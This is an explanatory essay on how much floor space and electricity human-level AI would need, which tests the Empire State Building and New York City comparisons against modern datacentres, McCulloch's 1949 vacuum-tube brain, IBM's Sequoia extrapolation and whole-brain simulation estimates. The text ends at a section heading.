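# How large a datacentre for human-level AI would need to be, in floor space and electricity

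## What the question asks, and the units for answering it

A datacentre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The size of a datacentre for human-level artificial intelligence (AI) can be measured by the floor space its machines would fill and the electricity they would use. A popular claim is that human-level AI would need a building like the Empire State Building and as much power as New York City. The comparison with the Empire State Building comes from a 1949 thought experiment about a brain made of vacuum tubes, and the comparison with New York City appears today in headlines about planned AI sites.

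Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as human-level AI. Here it means an AI system that can do the cognitive work of a typical skilled person across most fields. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A system that could keep a firm's books as well as a trained bookkeeper and debug software as well as a working programmer would come much closer.

That definition specifies what a system can do but not how it does it. One approach is to simulate a human brain, tracking its cells and the connections between them. The computer has to simulate all the biology the modeller includes, whether or not thinking depends on it, so more detail requires more computation.

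AI companies instead build a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the one-off computation that sets those numbers, and it occupies many chips for weeks or months. According to Lynette Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, Meta used 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024.

Inference is running a trained model to get work out of it, and a copy is one running instance of the model doing one stream of work. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the speed of frontier models at around 100 words a second. At that rate, a copy that never paused would write more than eight million words a day. So one copy can't be counted as one human worker, even when their work is equally good.

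The popular claim could therefore be about a simulated brain, one running copy, a training run or a large population of copies. The answers differ by several factors of ten, so readers can't check a figure for "human-level AI" unless they know which of these it describes. Training needs a great many chips at once, but a company trains a given model only once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. The computing power needed to run them grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

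### Computation

Engineers count a model's arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.1 × 2.7. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. Epoch AI compares Apple's 2024 iPad Pro, which does about 38 trillion FLOP/s, with the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the iPad around 400,000 years, even if it had enough memory.

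The usual reference chip is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. It does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a number format that keeps roughly three significant digits. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 32 million years to do what the chip does in one second.

Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, each worth 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used a cluster of 25,000 older chips at about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s each. That comes to 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7,500 H100-equivalents.

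Bye's figures for Llama allow a similar check on training time. The run took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 16,000 H100s at full speed do 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so it would take at least 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and one another. Assuming the chips average 40% of full speed, the run would last about 72 days.

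### Power, energy and cooling

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for three hours uses three kilowatt-hours of energy, but its power is 1,000 watts throughout. Megawatts (MW, a million watts) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) are convenient units for large users. One megawatt supplies 800 to 1,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb in *Power Trends 2026* (2026) by the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the non-profit that runs the state's electricity grid.

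A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of one gigawatt adds up to 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Seattle uses about 9,000 GWh a year, so Epoch AI puts its average draw at about one gigawatt.

Datacentre power figures need care because they can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A PUE of 1.2 means 20 watts of overhead for every 100 watts of computing.

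Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power. The largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, was the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's default PUE is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, including Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. At 1.2, New Carlisle's facility power would be about 1,240 MW. The difference of roughly 200 MW is a quarter of San Diego's average demand, which Epoch AI gives as about 800 MW.

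These figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may not always run at full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its IT figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle.

The same distinction applies to a single chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 W. Eight H100s usually share a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and the manufacturer's maximum for the server is about 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per H100. A PUE of 1.2 raises that to 1.5 kW, and a PUE of 1.4 raises it to 1.8 kW. Servers in use tend to draw somewhat less than their rated maximum, so 1.4 kW is a reasonable estimate of the facility power for one H100, though a cautious planner would use more. At that rate, the 16,000 chips that trained Llama would have drawn about 22 MW.

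Newer chips do more computation per watt. Many AI sites now use Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Epoch AI estimates that the rack draws over 100 kW, or about 1.4 kW per chip before cooling, and each chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. With cooling, that makes roughly 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, half the older figure. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated its planned computing capacity at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or two million H100-equivalents, on a campus planned for 1.2 GW, which is 0.6 kW each.

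The power needed per H100-equivalent should keep falling. Bye relays a forecast, also from Epoch AI, that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 20 million H100-equivalents and 6 GW, or 0.3 kW per H100-equivalent. Estimates that assume H100s at 1.4 kW each therefore overstate the electricity that current hardware would need, probably by a factor of about two.

### Floor space

Gross floor area is the total area of all the floors of a building. Site area is the whole plot, including empty land, substations and power plants. The Empire State Building has about 62 acres of floor on a site of about two acres.

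Published figures for that floor area disagree. The Skyscraper Center, a database of tall buildings, gives 2,248,355 square feet (208,879 square metres), counting only the floors within the tower's footprint. *Project Case Study* (2017), a summary of the building's energy refit, gives 2.7 million square feet, and the news site Trellis gives 2.85 million. The middle figure is sensible to use. Using either of the others would change a result by less than a fifth, which hardly matters when estimates of the machine inside differ by factors of a thousand.

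Confusing floor area with site area matters much more. The Abilene campus covers 875 acres, or about 38 million square feet. That equals the floor area of 14 Empire State Buildings, but much of the campus is land with no computers on it. Manhattan, with a land area of about 23 square miles (59 square kilometres), is a better comparison for site area. Abilene would take up about one-seventeenth of the island.

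The Empire State Building itself uses little energy. *How the Empire State Building Cut Its Emissions by 54%*, by the engineering firm NY Engineers, cites a state case study that put the building's use at 244,011 million BTU a year as of 2019. That equals about 71,500 megawatt-hours, or an average of 8 MW. The total seems to include heating and all other energy, so the electrical demand alone should be lower.

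Power density is watts divided by gross floor area, and the Empire State Building's is about 3 watts per square foot. Computers use far more power per square foot. The same 8 MW would run about 80 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Each rack takes up around half a square metre, so without aisles or cooling equipment all 80 would fit on 40 square metres, the floor area of a small flat.

### New York City's electricity

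New York City used 49,703 GWh of electricity in 2024, including losses in the wires, according to NYISO's *2025 Load & Capacity Data Report* (2025). Averaged over the year's 8,784 hours, that is 5.7 GW. Bye, like many writers, rounds this to 5 GW, which is about an eighth too low.

New York City's electricity demand rises on hot afternoons, when air conditioners run, and falls at night and in mild weather. Peak demand is the highest level it reaches, which NYISO measures as an average over one hour. In 2024 the city was drawing 10,001 MW in the hour when statewide demand was highest. The city's own highest hour may have come at another time, so its true peak was at least that large. That figure is about 1.8 times the city's average demand.

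New York State's demand peaked at 28,990 MW in the summer of 2024, below the 31,264 MW that NYISO calculates typical weather would have produced. For 2026, NYISO forecast that New York City would use 50,100 GWh and reach a summer peak of 10,790 MW, 1.9 times its average demand. From 2015 to 2024, the city's average demand ranged from 5.5 to 6.1 GW and its summer peak from 9.8 to 11.0 GW. NYISO expects the city's annual use in 2035 to be only about 9% above its 2024 level, so the city's demand is a stable unit of comparison.

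"As much electricity as New York City" can mean the city's average demand, a little under 6 GW, or its peak, a little under 11 GW. A datacentre's demand is much steadier than a city's, because its owners want to keep expensive chips running day and night. A site that drew 5 GW all year would use 43,800 GWh, or 88% of New York's total for 2024, but would draw only half as much as the city does on a hot summer afternoon. A site that drew as much as the city's peak all year would use about 1.8 times the city's energy. The average is the right comparison for fuel and electricity bills, and the peak is the right one for the power stations and lines that a grid must have ready.

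Confusing power with energy can be just as misleading. The Llama training run, at 22 MW for 72 days, would have used about 39 GWh, which is as much as New York City uses in seven hours.

The human brain runs on about 20 W, around a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. The brains of New York's roughly 8.5 million residents together need about 170 MW, or 3% of the city's average electricity demand. The brain shows how little power biology needs for human intelligence, but present chips could not match it. One H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws as much power as 70 brains.

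The table converts each power yardstick into the number of H100s that it could run at 1.4 kW apiece.

| Yardstick | Power | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 20 W | 1/70 of one |
| Empire State Building, average, all energy | about 8 MW | 5,800 |
| San Diego, average | about 800 MW | 570,000 |
| Seattle, average | about 1 GW | 730,000 |
| New York City, average, 2024 | 5.7 GW | 4.0 million |
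| New York City, summer peak, 2024 | 10.0 GW | 7.1 million |

These numbers can be used to test whether one machine could fit both halves of the popular claim. To use New York's average demand inside 2.7 million square feet, a datacentre would need a power density of about 2,100 watts per square foot, some 700 times that of the Empire State Building. The racks are dense enough, but the difficulty is removing the heat, and Epoch AI notes that the cooling equipment of large AI sites has to stand outdoors. If a datacentre instead drew 100 watts per square foot, or 100 MW per million square feet, one with the floor space of the Empire State Building would draw 270 MW, and it would take 21 of them to match the city's average demand.

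## The vacuum-tube brain of 1949: the Empire State Building and Niagara Falls

A vacuum tube is a glass bulb with the air pumped out. Inside, a hot metal part called the cathode gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a wire grid lets the current through or stops it. The first electronic computers used thousands of these tubes as switches. In the winter of 1949 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch told a meeting of electrical engineers in New York what a machine would need if it had as many tubes as a person has nerve cells. The comparison with the Empire State Building probably comes from his remarks, although he didn't mention that building.

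McCulloch, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Illinois, had worked with the logician Walter Pitts on a mathematical theory of neurons (nerve cells) as logical switches, which they published in 1943. His 1949 address, *The Brain as a Computing Machine*, described the brain as about ten billion relays, each of which at any moment either sends a pulse or does not. A relay is a switch that lets one electrical signal control another. He estimated that a neuron was about a thousand times slower than a vacuum tube, but was far smaller and used far less power. He told the engineers that "a large building could not house" a tube computer with as many relays as a human head, and that it would take Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it.

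He showed no working, and some of his other figures were inaccurate. He said ENIAC, the computer the University of Pennsylvania had built for the US Army, had "some 10,000 tubes", when it had about 18,000. He also estimated that the brain heats its blood by a quarter of a kilocalorie a minute and converted this to 2.4 watts. The correct conversion is about 17 watts, close to the modern figure of 20. At a symposium in 1955 he gave a better figure, calling the brain a "three-pint, three-pound, twenty-five-watt computer" (reproduced in History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain*, 2014).

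### How the Empire State Building came in

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall instead credits the saying to Vannevar Bush. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, which he quoted in 2009 on the Foresight Institute's website, Hall wrote that Bush had predicted "electronic brains" the size of the Empire State Building, with Niagara Falls to cool them. Bush is a plausible source because he ran American military research during the Second World War and had designed the differential analyzer, a well-known calculating machine.

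The attribution to Bush is unconfirmed. Hall cites no speech, article or book, and his version has the same two parts as McCulloch's, a huge building and Niagara. Bush may have said something similar, but the documented source is McCulloch.

The magazines of the time don't supply the missing link. Time covered McCulloch's address the week after he gave it, opening with his comparison of neurons to relays. The passage on McCulloch in Time's *The Thinking Machine* (1950) mentions the ten billion neurons and the thousandfold speed of tubes, but not the Empire State Building or Niagara Falls. *You're Not Very Smart After All*, John Kobler's long article on the new computers in The Saturday Evening Post (1950), mentions Bush's analyzer by name but includes neither comparison.

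Halacy (1962) wrote in *Computers*, a popular introduction to the subject, that early attempts to design a machine with the capacity of a brain had led to plans for something "roughly the size of the Pentagon", with its own Niagara for power and cooling and a price that the world couldn't afford. He named neither McCulloch nor Bush. Of all these writers, only Hall names the Empire State Building, 58 years after McCulloch's address, though an earlier printed version may well exist. The evidence is too thin to support even a best guess, but it is consistent with McCulloch's unnamed building having picked up a famous name as people retold the story.

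### Rebuilding the estimate from ENIAC

ENIAC is the natural comparison because it was the best-known large electronic computer when McCulloch spoke. It drew about 150 kW, including its cooling blowers, though some later accounts give 174 kW. Dividing 150 kW by its 18,000 tubes gives 8.3 watts per tube. More than half of that kept the cathodes hot, which is necessary whether or not a tube is switching.

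Ten billion tubes would be enough for about 556,000 ENIACs, which would draw 83 GW at 150 kW each. That is nearly 15 times New York City's average demand today and about two and a half times the combined average output of all US power stations in 1949, roughly 34 GW. At the higher figure of 174 kW each, the machines would draw 97 GW.

Niagara could not have powered McCulloch's machine. In 1949 the power stations on the American and Canadian banks could generate somewhat over 1 GW between them, and the machine would have needed 70 or 80 times as much. Better turbines wouldn't have closed the gap, because the river itself carries too little power. About 5,700 cubic metres of water a second drop some 50 metres at the falls, which releases 2.8 GW (flow × drop × density of water × gravity). Even the whole descent from Lake Erie to Lake Ontario, about 99 metres, yields only 5.5 GW.

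The river would have been more useful for cooling the machine than for powering it. Warming that flow by one degree Celsius takes about 24 GW, so 83 GW of waste heat would have warmed the Niagara by about 3.5 degrees, which would have harmed the fish.

The comparison with the Empire State Building is less certain because accounts of ENIAC's size refer to different things. Its cabinets were about 100 feet long and about 3 feet deep. The room that held them was about 30 by 50 feet, and many histories give 1,800 square feet. The table shows each area multiplied by 556,000 and divided by the building's 2.7 million square feet.

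| Floor area counted for one ENIAC | Total floor area | Empire State Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets only, 300 sq ft | 167 million sq ft | 62 |
| Room, 1,500 sq ft | 833 million sq ft | 310 |
| Commonly quoted figure, 1,800 sq ft | 1 billion sq ft | 370 |

The cabinets-only figure leaves no room for technicians, so a few hundred buildings is the fairer estimate. A billion square feet on a single storey would cover Manhattan one and a half times. Hall remarked that the Empire State Building estimate was conservative for the technology of its day, and by this calculation it was at least 60 times too small.

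Halacy's line about the price is also sound. ENIAC cost a little under $500,000, so 556,000 of them would have cost about $270 billion, roughly the entire output of the American economy in 1949. Mass production would have lowered the cost, but breakdowns would have raised it. ENIAC lost a tube about every two days. At the same rate per tube, the larger machine would have lost three every second, and someone would have had to find and replace each one.

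Smaller tubes would narrow the gap. Niagara then produced about 1 GW, which would have allowed each of the ten billion tubes only about a tenth of a watt. Tubes for hearing aids came near that, so McCulloch's Niagara estimate was not absurd as a hope for what engineers might do. But that much power was far too little for the tubes in the computers he was describing.

### Did each neuron need its own tube?

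All of this assumes that one tube stands for one neuron, a common idea at the time. Time's *In Man's Image*, an article on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, explained that a tube gives a yes-or-no answer, roughly as a neuron does. According to Panorama's *Machine to copy brain's methods* (1960), investigators at University College London were assembling a machine with about 4,000 tubes, each the equivalent of one nerve cell, to recognise letters and simple words. Matching the number of neurons in a brain would have taken two and a half million of those machines.

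But a tube can switch a thousand times while a neuron switches once, so one tube could simulate a thousand neurons by computing what each does in the next millisecond, one after another, before that millisecond ends. Engineers call this time-sharing. Ten million tubes could then simulate ten billion neurons. At 8.3 watts per tube, as in ENIAC, they would draw 83 MW, less than a tenth of what Niagara produced. They would take up about a million square feet, less than half of the Empire State Building.

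In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, a talk he gave in September 1948 and may have revised before it was printed, McCulloch said that tubes were a thousand times as fast as neurons, so ten million of them could match a brain. He then asked for Niagara Falls to supply the current and the Niagara River to carry away the heat. A few months later he asked the engineers in New York for the same falls and river to run a machine with a thousand times as many relays. Niagara was a vivid way of saying "far too much". He can't have calculated that both machines needed it, and probably hadn't calculated it for either.

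Time-sharing requires memory, because a tube must have a record of each neuron's state when it returns to that neuron. The usual electronic store was the flip-flop, two switches wired so that each holds the other in place. One flip-flop stores one bit, a single yes or no. Even with both switches in one glass bulb, ten billion neurons would need ten billion bulbs merely to record which had just fired. That brings the power back to 83 GW, which cancels the saving from time-sharing.

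McCulloch told his audience in 1949 that flip-flop memory would need too much space and energy. In the discussion after the 1948 talk, the mathematician John von Neumann, who was then designing a computer at Princeton, had said he suspected that a memory made only of neurons would need more neurons than a person has.

Memories that needed fewer tubes were on the way. *The Thinking Machine* describes a tube from Manchester, England, that stored numbers as dots on its flat end, where the machine could read or erase them in a few millionths of a second. If one dot takes five millionths of a second to read and rewrite, each memory tube can serve 200 neurons per millisecond, and ten billion neurons need 50 million memory tubes. If these also draw 8.3 watts apiece, they add about 420 MW to the 83 MW for switching. The machine would then fill a little over two Empire State Buildings and need 500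 MW, about half of Niagara's output. This is the only version of the tube brain that comes close to the saying.

It still leaves out the connections. In a machine with one tube per neuron, the wiring determines which neuron signals to which. A time-sharing machine has to look this up in a stored list. McCulloch estimated that a large neuron has as many as a thousand incoming connections, and identifying one neuron among ten billion takes 34 bits. If every neuron had a thousand connections, the list would run to 3.4 × 10^14 bits. A Manchester tube held around a thousand bits, so the list alone would fill 340 billion tubes. These would draw about 2,800 GW, over 30 times as much as the machine with one tube per neuron.

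Designers had ways to reduce that. Harvard's Mark III computer stored numbers as magnetised spots on spinning drums, which used far less power per bit than tubes. But each spot came round only once per turn, which took several milliseconds, so a brain built on magnetic drums would have run slower than a living one. McCulloch argued that genes could specify the connections of only about ten thousand neurons, and that chance and experience settled the rest. A machine could regenerate the random wiring from a short rule instead of storing it, but it would still have to store the changes made by experience, which make one person's knowledge differ from another's.

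Its connections also make a neuron more complicated than a switch. McCulloch told the engineers that whether a big nerve cell fires depends on particular combinations of its thousand or so inputs, and that tubes would need several grids to imitate it. An ordinary computer would imitate it by adding up the inputs. Ten billion neurons with a thousand inputs each, at McCulloch's average of 20 pulses a second, would require 2 × 10^14 additions a second. ENIAC did about 5,000. Matching the brain this way would take 40 billion ENIACs and six million gigawatts, around 300 times the world's current rate of energy use.

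That figure overstates what a tube machine would need, since ENIAC added ten-digit numbers, whereas a purpose-built circuit could sum many weak signals at once through resistors. Even so, the choice of unit matters much more than the neuron count. Counting connections instead of cells raises the answer about 70,000-fold, while correcting McCulloch's ten billion neurons to the modern count of about 86 billion raises it less than ninefold.

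### What transistors changed

A transistor does the same switching in a piece of solid semiconductor, with no cathode to heat. Bell Laboratories announced it in 1948, and McCulloch mentioned it to the engineers the following winter as the most exciting parallel with the nerve cell. He thought engineers could not compete with nature until they could print a tube's working parts on plastic, separated only by films one molecule thick. Chipmakers later did something very similar, printing transistors on silicon instead of plastic.

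The first gains came well before that. TRADIC, which Bell Laboratories built for the US Air Force in 1954, had about 700 transistors and ran on less than 100 watts, or at most 0.14 watts for each transistor and its surrounding parts. Ten billion transistors at that rate would draw about 1.4 GW, so with 1954 technology Niagara could almost have powered a machine with one transistor per neuron. When Halacy wrote about the Pentagon-sized brain in 1962, he already considered it outdated. He explained that transistors needed little power and that computers had shrunk as soon as transistors replaced tubes.

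Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, nearly one for every neuron in a human brain, on a piece of silicon less than three centimetres across. It draws 700 watts, or about 9 billionths of a watt per transistor, roughly a billionth of what each tube in ENIAC used. Matching McCulloch's ten billion relays would take an eighth of the chip's transistors and about 88 watts.

This does not make an H100 equivalent to a brain. A transistor switches far faster than a neuron but does much less each time, and a chip with one transistor per neuron has none left to represent each neuron's thousand connections. When computing power became cheap enough for researchers to try simulating large parts of a brain, they included the connections, and their power estimates rose back into the gigawatts.

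## Simulating the brain cell by cell: IBM's 12-gigawatt estimate

In August 2014 the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's work on brain-inspired chips, estimated that simulating a network with as many connections as a human brain, at the brain's own speed, would take 12 GW on ordinary computers (Modha, 2014, *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*). He extrapolated from a simulation his team had run two years earlier on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

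### The run on Sequoia

Sequoia had 96 racks holding 98,304 small computers, or nodes, with 1,572,864 processor cores available to programs. Each node stored a share of the network, updated it in steps of one simulated millisecond and sent signals to other nodes. *10^14*, IBM's report on the run (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012), describes a network of 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10^14 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, taking about 13 minutes to simulate 500 steps, or half a second of activity.

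The simulated neurons were very simple. Each one added up its incoming signals, let the total leak away over time and sent out a pulse, called a spike, when the total rose high enough. The simulation had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only about 256 synapses, while a real neuron has more than a thousand on average. Only the total number of synapses was on a human scale. Wong and colleagues cite estimates of 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^14 for the brain. DARPA, the US military research agency that sponsored the work, had set a target of 10^14.

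IBM ran the simulation to test a design for a new kind of chip, and the network's long-distance wiring followed a map of a macaque monkey's brain. Modha (2012) wrote in announcing the result, "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain."

### From 7.9 megawatts to two cities

Sequoia drew 7.9 MW, according to insideHPC's *Inside the Sequoia Supercomputer at LLNL* (2014). If one Sequoia runs the network 1,542 times slower than real time, 1,542 Sequoias might run it in real time, drawing 7.9 × 1,542, or about 12,180 MW. Modha didn't show his working, but this is almost certainly how he got 12 GW.

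Before Sequoia was built, an IBM executive said it would fit into 3,500 square feet, according to ServerWatch's *20 Fold Leap in Supercomputing for Big Blue*. At that size, 1,542 copies would take up 5.4 million square feet, or two Empire State Buildings, with no space for the equipment around the machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fact sheet on its computer building, *Terascale Simulation Facility*, gives a machine room of 48,000 square feet with 30 MW for the machines. At that density, 12 GW would need about 19 million square feet, or seven Empire State Buildings.

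*Brainlike Computers, Learning From Experience* (Markoff, 2013), a New York Times article, reported Modha himself as saying that real-time simulation would take as much electricity as San Francisco and New York together, but gave no wattage. Twelve gigawatts is about twice New York City's average demand and slightly above its highest summer peak of the past decade, so the comparison works if Modha meant peak demand. Markoff also described the network as having roughly 10 billion neurons, which was DARPA's target, rather than the 530 billion in IBM's report.

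There is a better source than the vacuum-tube brain for the claim that such a machine would need the space of several Empire State Buildings and as much power as New York. But that source describes 2012 hardware simulating a simplified network, and the multiplication behind the estimate is shaky.

### Where the multiplication may fail

Multiplying by the slowdown assumes that 1,542 times as many nodes would run the simulation 1,542 times as fast. Wong and colleagues did a similar test by running a network of fixed size on more and more racks, and they described the results as excellent. But their largest increase was fourfold, and a real-time machine would need an increase nearly 400 times larger. It would have about 150 million nodes, each simulating some 3,500 neurons, and all of them would have to exchange spikes within every millisecond. If communication between nodes couldn't keep up,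 a real-time simulation would need more than 12 GW.

Applying the same method to a smaller simulation the team ran earlier in 2012 gives roughly 4 GW, about a third of the 12 GW estimate. That simulation had 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, and it ran only 388 times slower than real time on 16 racks of the same type of computer. At Sequoia's power per rack, 16 racks would draw 1.3 MW, so running in real time would take 510 MW. Scaling that up to the larger network, which had about eight times as many synapses, gives the 4 GW figure. Each node in the larger run had about 30% more of the network to simulate, which explains only part of the difference. The neurons may also have fired at different rates.

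Cooling would add to both. The 7.9 MW appears to cover only the computing hardware, and a PUE of 1.2 would raise 12.2 GW to 14.6 GW.

Newer hardware lowers the figure much more than cooling raises it. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system in June 2012*, Sequoia reached 16.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the standard test for supercomputers, or about 2 billion FLOP/s per watt. In June 2026, TOP500 reported that the current leader, the Chinese machine LineShine, reached 52 billion FLOP/s per watt on the same test. If the efficiency of brain simulations had improved by the same factor, 12.2 GW would have fallen to about 480 MW. A calculation using Nvidia's H100 gives a similar result. The test uses 64-bit numbers, on which an H100 does roughly 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so matching 1,542 Sequoias would take about 375,000 chips and 525 MW.

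The largest reduction comes from replacing the simulation with the chip it simulated. IBM's program, Compass, simulated TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip, meaning one whose circuits work as neurons and synapses instead of running a program that imitates them. IBM unveiled the finished chip in 2014. It had one million neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on 70 milliwatts. Modha planned racks of 4,096 chips, each rack with a trillion synapses and a power draw of about 4 kW. About 130 of these racks would hold as many synapses as the Sequoia run and draw about half a megawatt. The 12 GW estimate was therefore for a conventional supercomputer imitating TrueNorth chips, which would themselves need over 20,000 times less power.

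Discover's *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain* reported that Modha hoped to reach human scale on 100 times the brain's power. That is 2 kW, and the planned racks would have needed about 250 times as much. The chip's synapses also couldn't learn, which Modha hoped to change in later versions.

### Furber's aircraft hangar

Steve Furber, a computer engineer who helped design the first ARM processor, expected a much smaller machine. In the University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain*, he said that a full-scale computer model of the human brain would need an aircraft hangar and tens of megawatts, with "a small power station just to keep it going". Livermore's machine room, with its 48,000 square feet and 30 MW, roughly matches that description. The Empire State Building has more than 50 times as much floor space.

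He didn't show his calculation there, but he had published a rough one years earlier. Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^4 inputs each, firing often enough to produce about 10^16 signals a second. He guessed that each signal would take ten instructions to process, so the simulation would need 10^17 instructions a second, or ten million processors of the speed he expected within a decade. At a few watts each, they would draw tens of megawatts.

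Furber's simulated brain had seven times as many synapses as IBM's, yet his power estimate was several hundred times lower. He counted the instructions the simulation requires and assumed that the processors would always be busy with them. IBM measured how long a real machine took, including the time its processors spent waiting for memory and for one another. Furber also had special hardware in mind. His own machine, SpiNNaker, links a million low-power ARM processors to simulate neurons.

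### How much detail a simulation needs

Both estimates treat a neuron as a simple device that adds up signals. Nobody knows whether that is enough to reproduce what a brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain at a series of levels, each including more biology than the one before. The table converts their figures to power at 1.4 kW per H100. Current chips would need about half as much power.

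| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 1.4 kW |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| Electrical currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 million | 14 GW |
| Small molecules (metabolism) | 10^25 | 10 billion | 14,000 GW |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 100 billion | 140,000 GW |
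| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 1 trillion | 1.4 million GW |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^15 | 1.4 billion GW |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^22 GW |

The level in the last row would need the power output of tens of thousands of suns. According to Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, the experts at the workshop behind the report thought the levels at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 were the most plausible. The power needed for those three ranges from 1.4 MW, the power of a small datacentre, to about 70% of the rate at which the world uses energy.

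Each figure is a product of three numbers, and two of the products look wrong. For spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand steps a second. The product is 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times what they printed, which raises the power to 14 MW. For electrical currents, they divided the brain into 10^15 compartments, small stretches of nerve fibre that each need their own equations, at 1,000 operations per simulated millisecond. That comes to 10^21 FLOP/s, but they got 10^22 by counting the full 1,000 operations for every tenth of a millisecond. The correction lowers the power from 14 GW to 1.4 GW. With both corrections, modelling the currents takes 100 times as much computing power as modelling the spikes, not 10,000 times.

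Memory changes the spiking estimate even more. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes for each of the 10^15 connections, or 8,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a thousand chips could hold only a hundredth of the network. Holding all of it would take 100,000 chips and 140 MW. Slower memory is cheaper and uses less power, but fetching connections from it would slow the simulation. A simulation at the level of electrical currents already needs one million chips by the corrected arithmetic, and the memory fits easily on them.

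### Simulations in 2025 and 2026

A simulation can avoid storing random wiring by regenerating it from a rule. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did this in 2005 to simulate 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. If each processor and its share of the machine drew 100 W, multiplying the total power by the slowdown gives about 11 GW for real time. That is close to Modha's figure, though Izhikevich's network was seven times larger.

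The largest recent run also recomputes connections. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. The whole machine draws 42.2 MW on the standard test, so a proportional share of the nodes would draw about 34 MW. The researchers based the number of neurons in each region and the wiring between regions on brain scans, and drew the individual connections at random. In a smaller test, recomputing the connections and storing a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth.

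The run reached only 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Brain simulation does very little arithmetic for each item it fetches from memory, and most messages between nodes are tiny, so operation counts such as those in the table understate the hardware a real simulation needs. Feng and colleagues also measured the efficiency lost as nodes are added, which Modha's multiplication ignores. For half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes gave 93% of the ideal speed-up, but going to 18,432 gave only 71%. They report that the main phase took about 2,900 seconds, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so the run can't be converted into a real-time power figure.

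In Europe, a team led from Italy and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany is preparing a run on JUPITER, the centre's supercomputer, which draws about 16 MW. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cerebral cortex. They ran networks on up to 1,024 chips of another machine. To estimate larger sizes, they had a few chips each build their share of the full network without building the rest. This tests whether the network would fit into memory, but not how fast it would run.

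Their smaller test, a model of a macaque's visual cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design. At that rate, running it in real time would take 480 chips, and a network with 100 trillion synapses would take about two million. At 250 to 300 W each, the chips alone would draw 500 to 600 MW. This is another long extrapolation, but the result is close to the half gigawatt that the Sequoia run would need on current hardware.

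More detailed simulations need far more electricity. In November 2025 a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Dueweke's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes its almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation modelled each neuron's electrical behaviour instead of treating the neuron as a point. It ran on 145,728 nodes, over nine-tenths of Fugaku, which draws about 30 MW. A human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses, so simulating one at the same detail and speed would need over 100 GW.

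### Why human-level AI need not copy a brain

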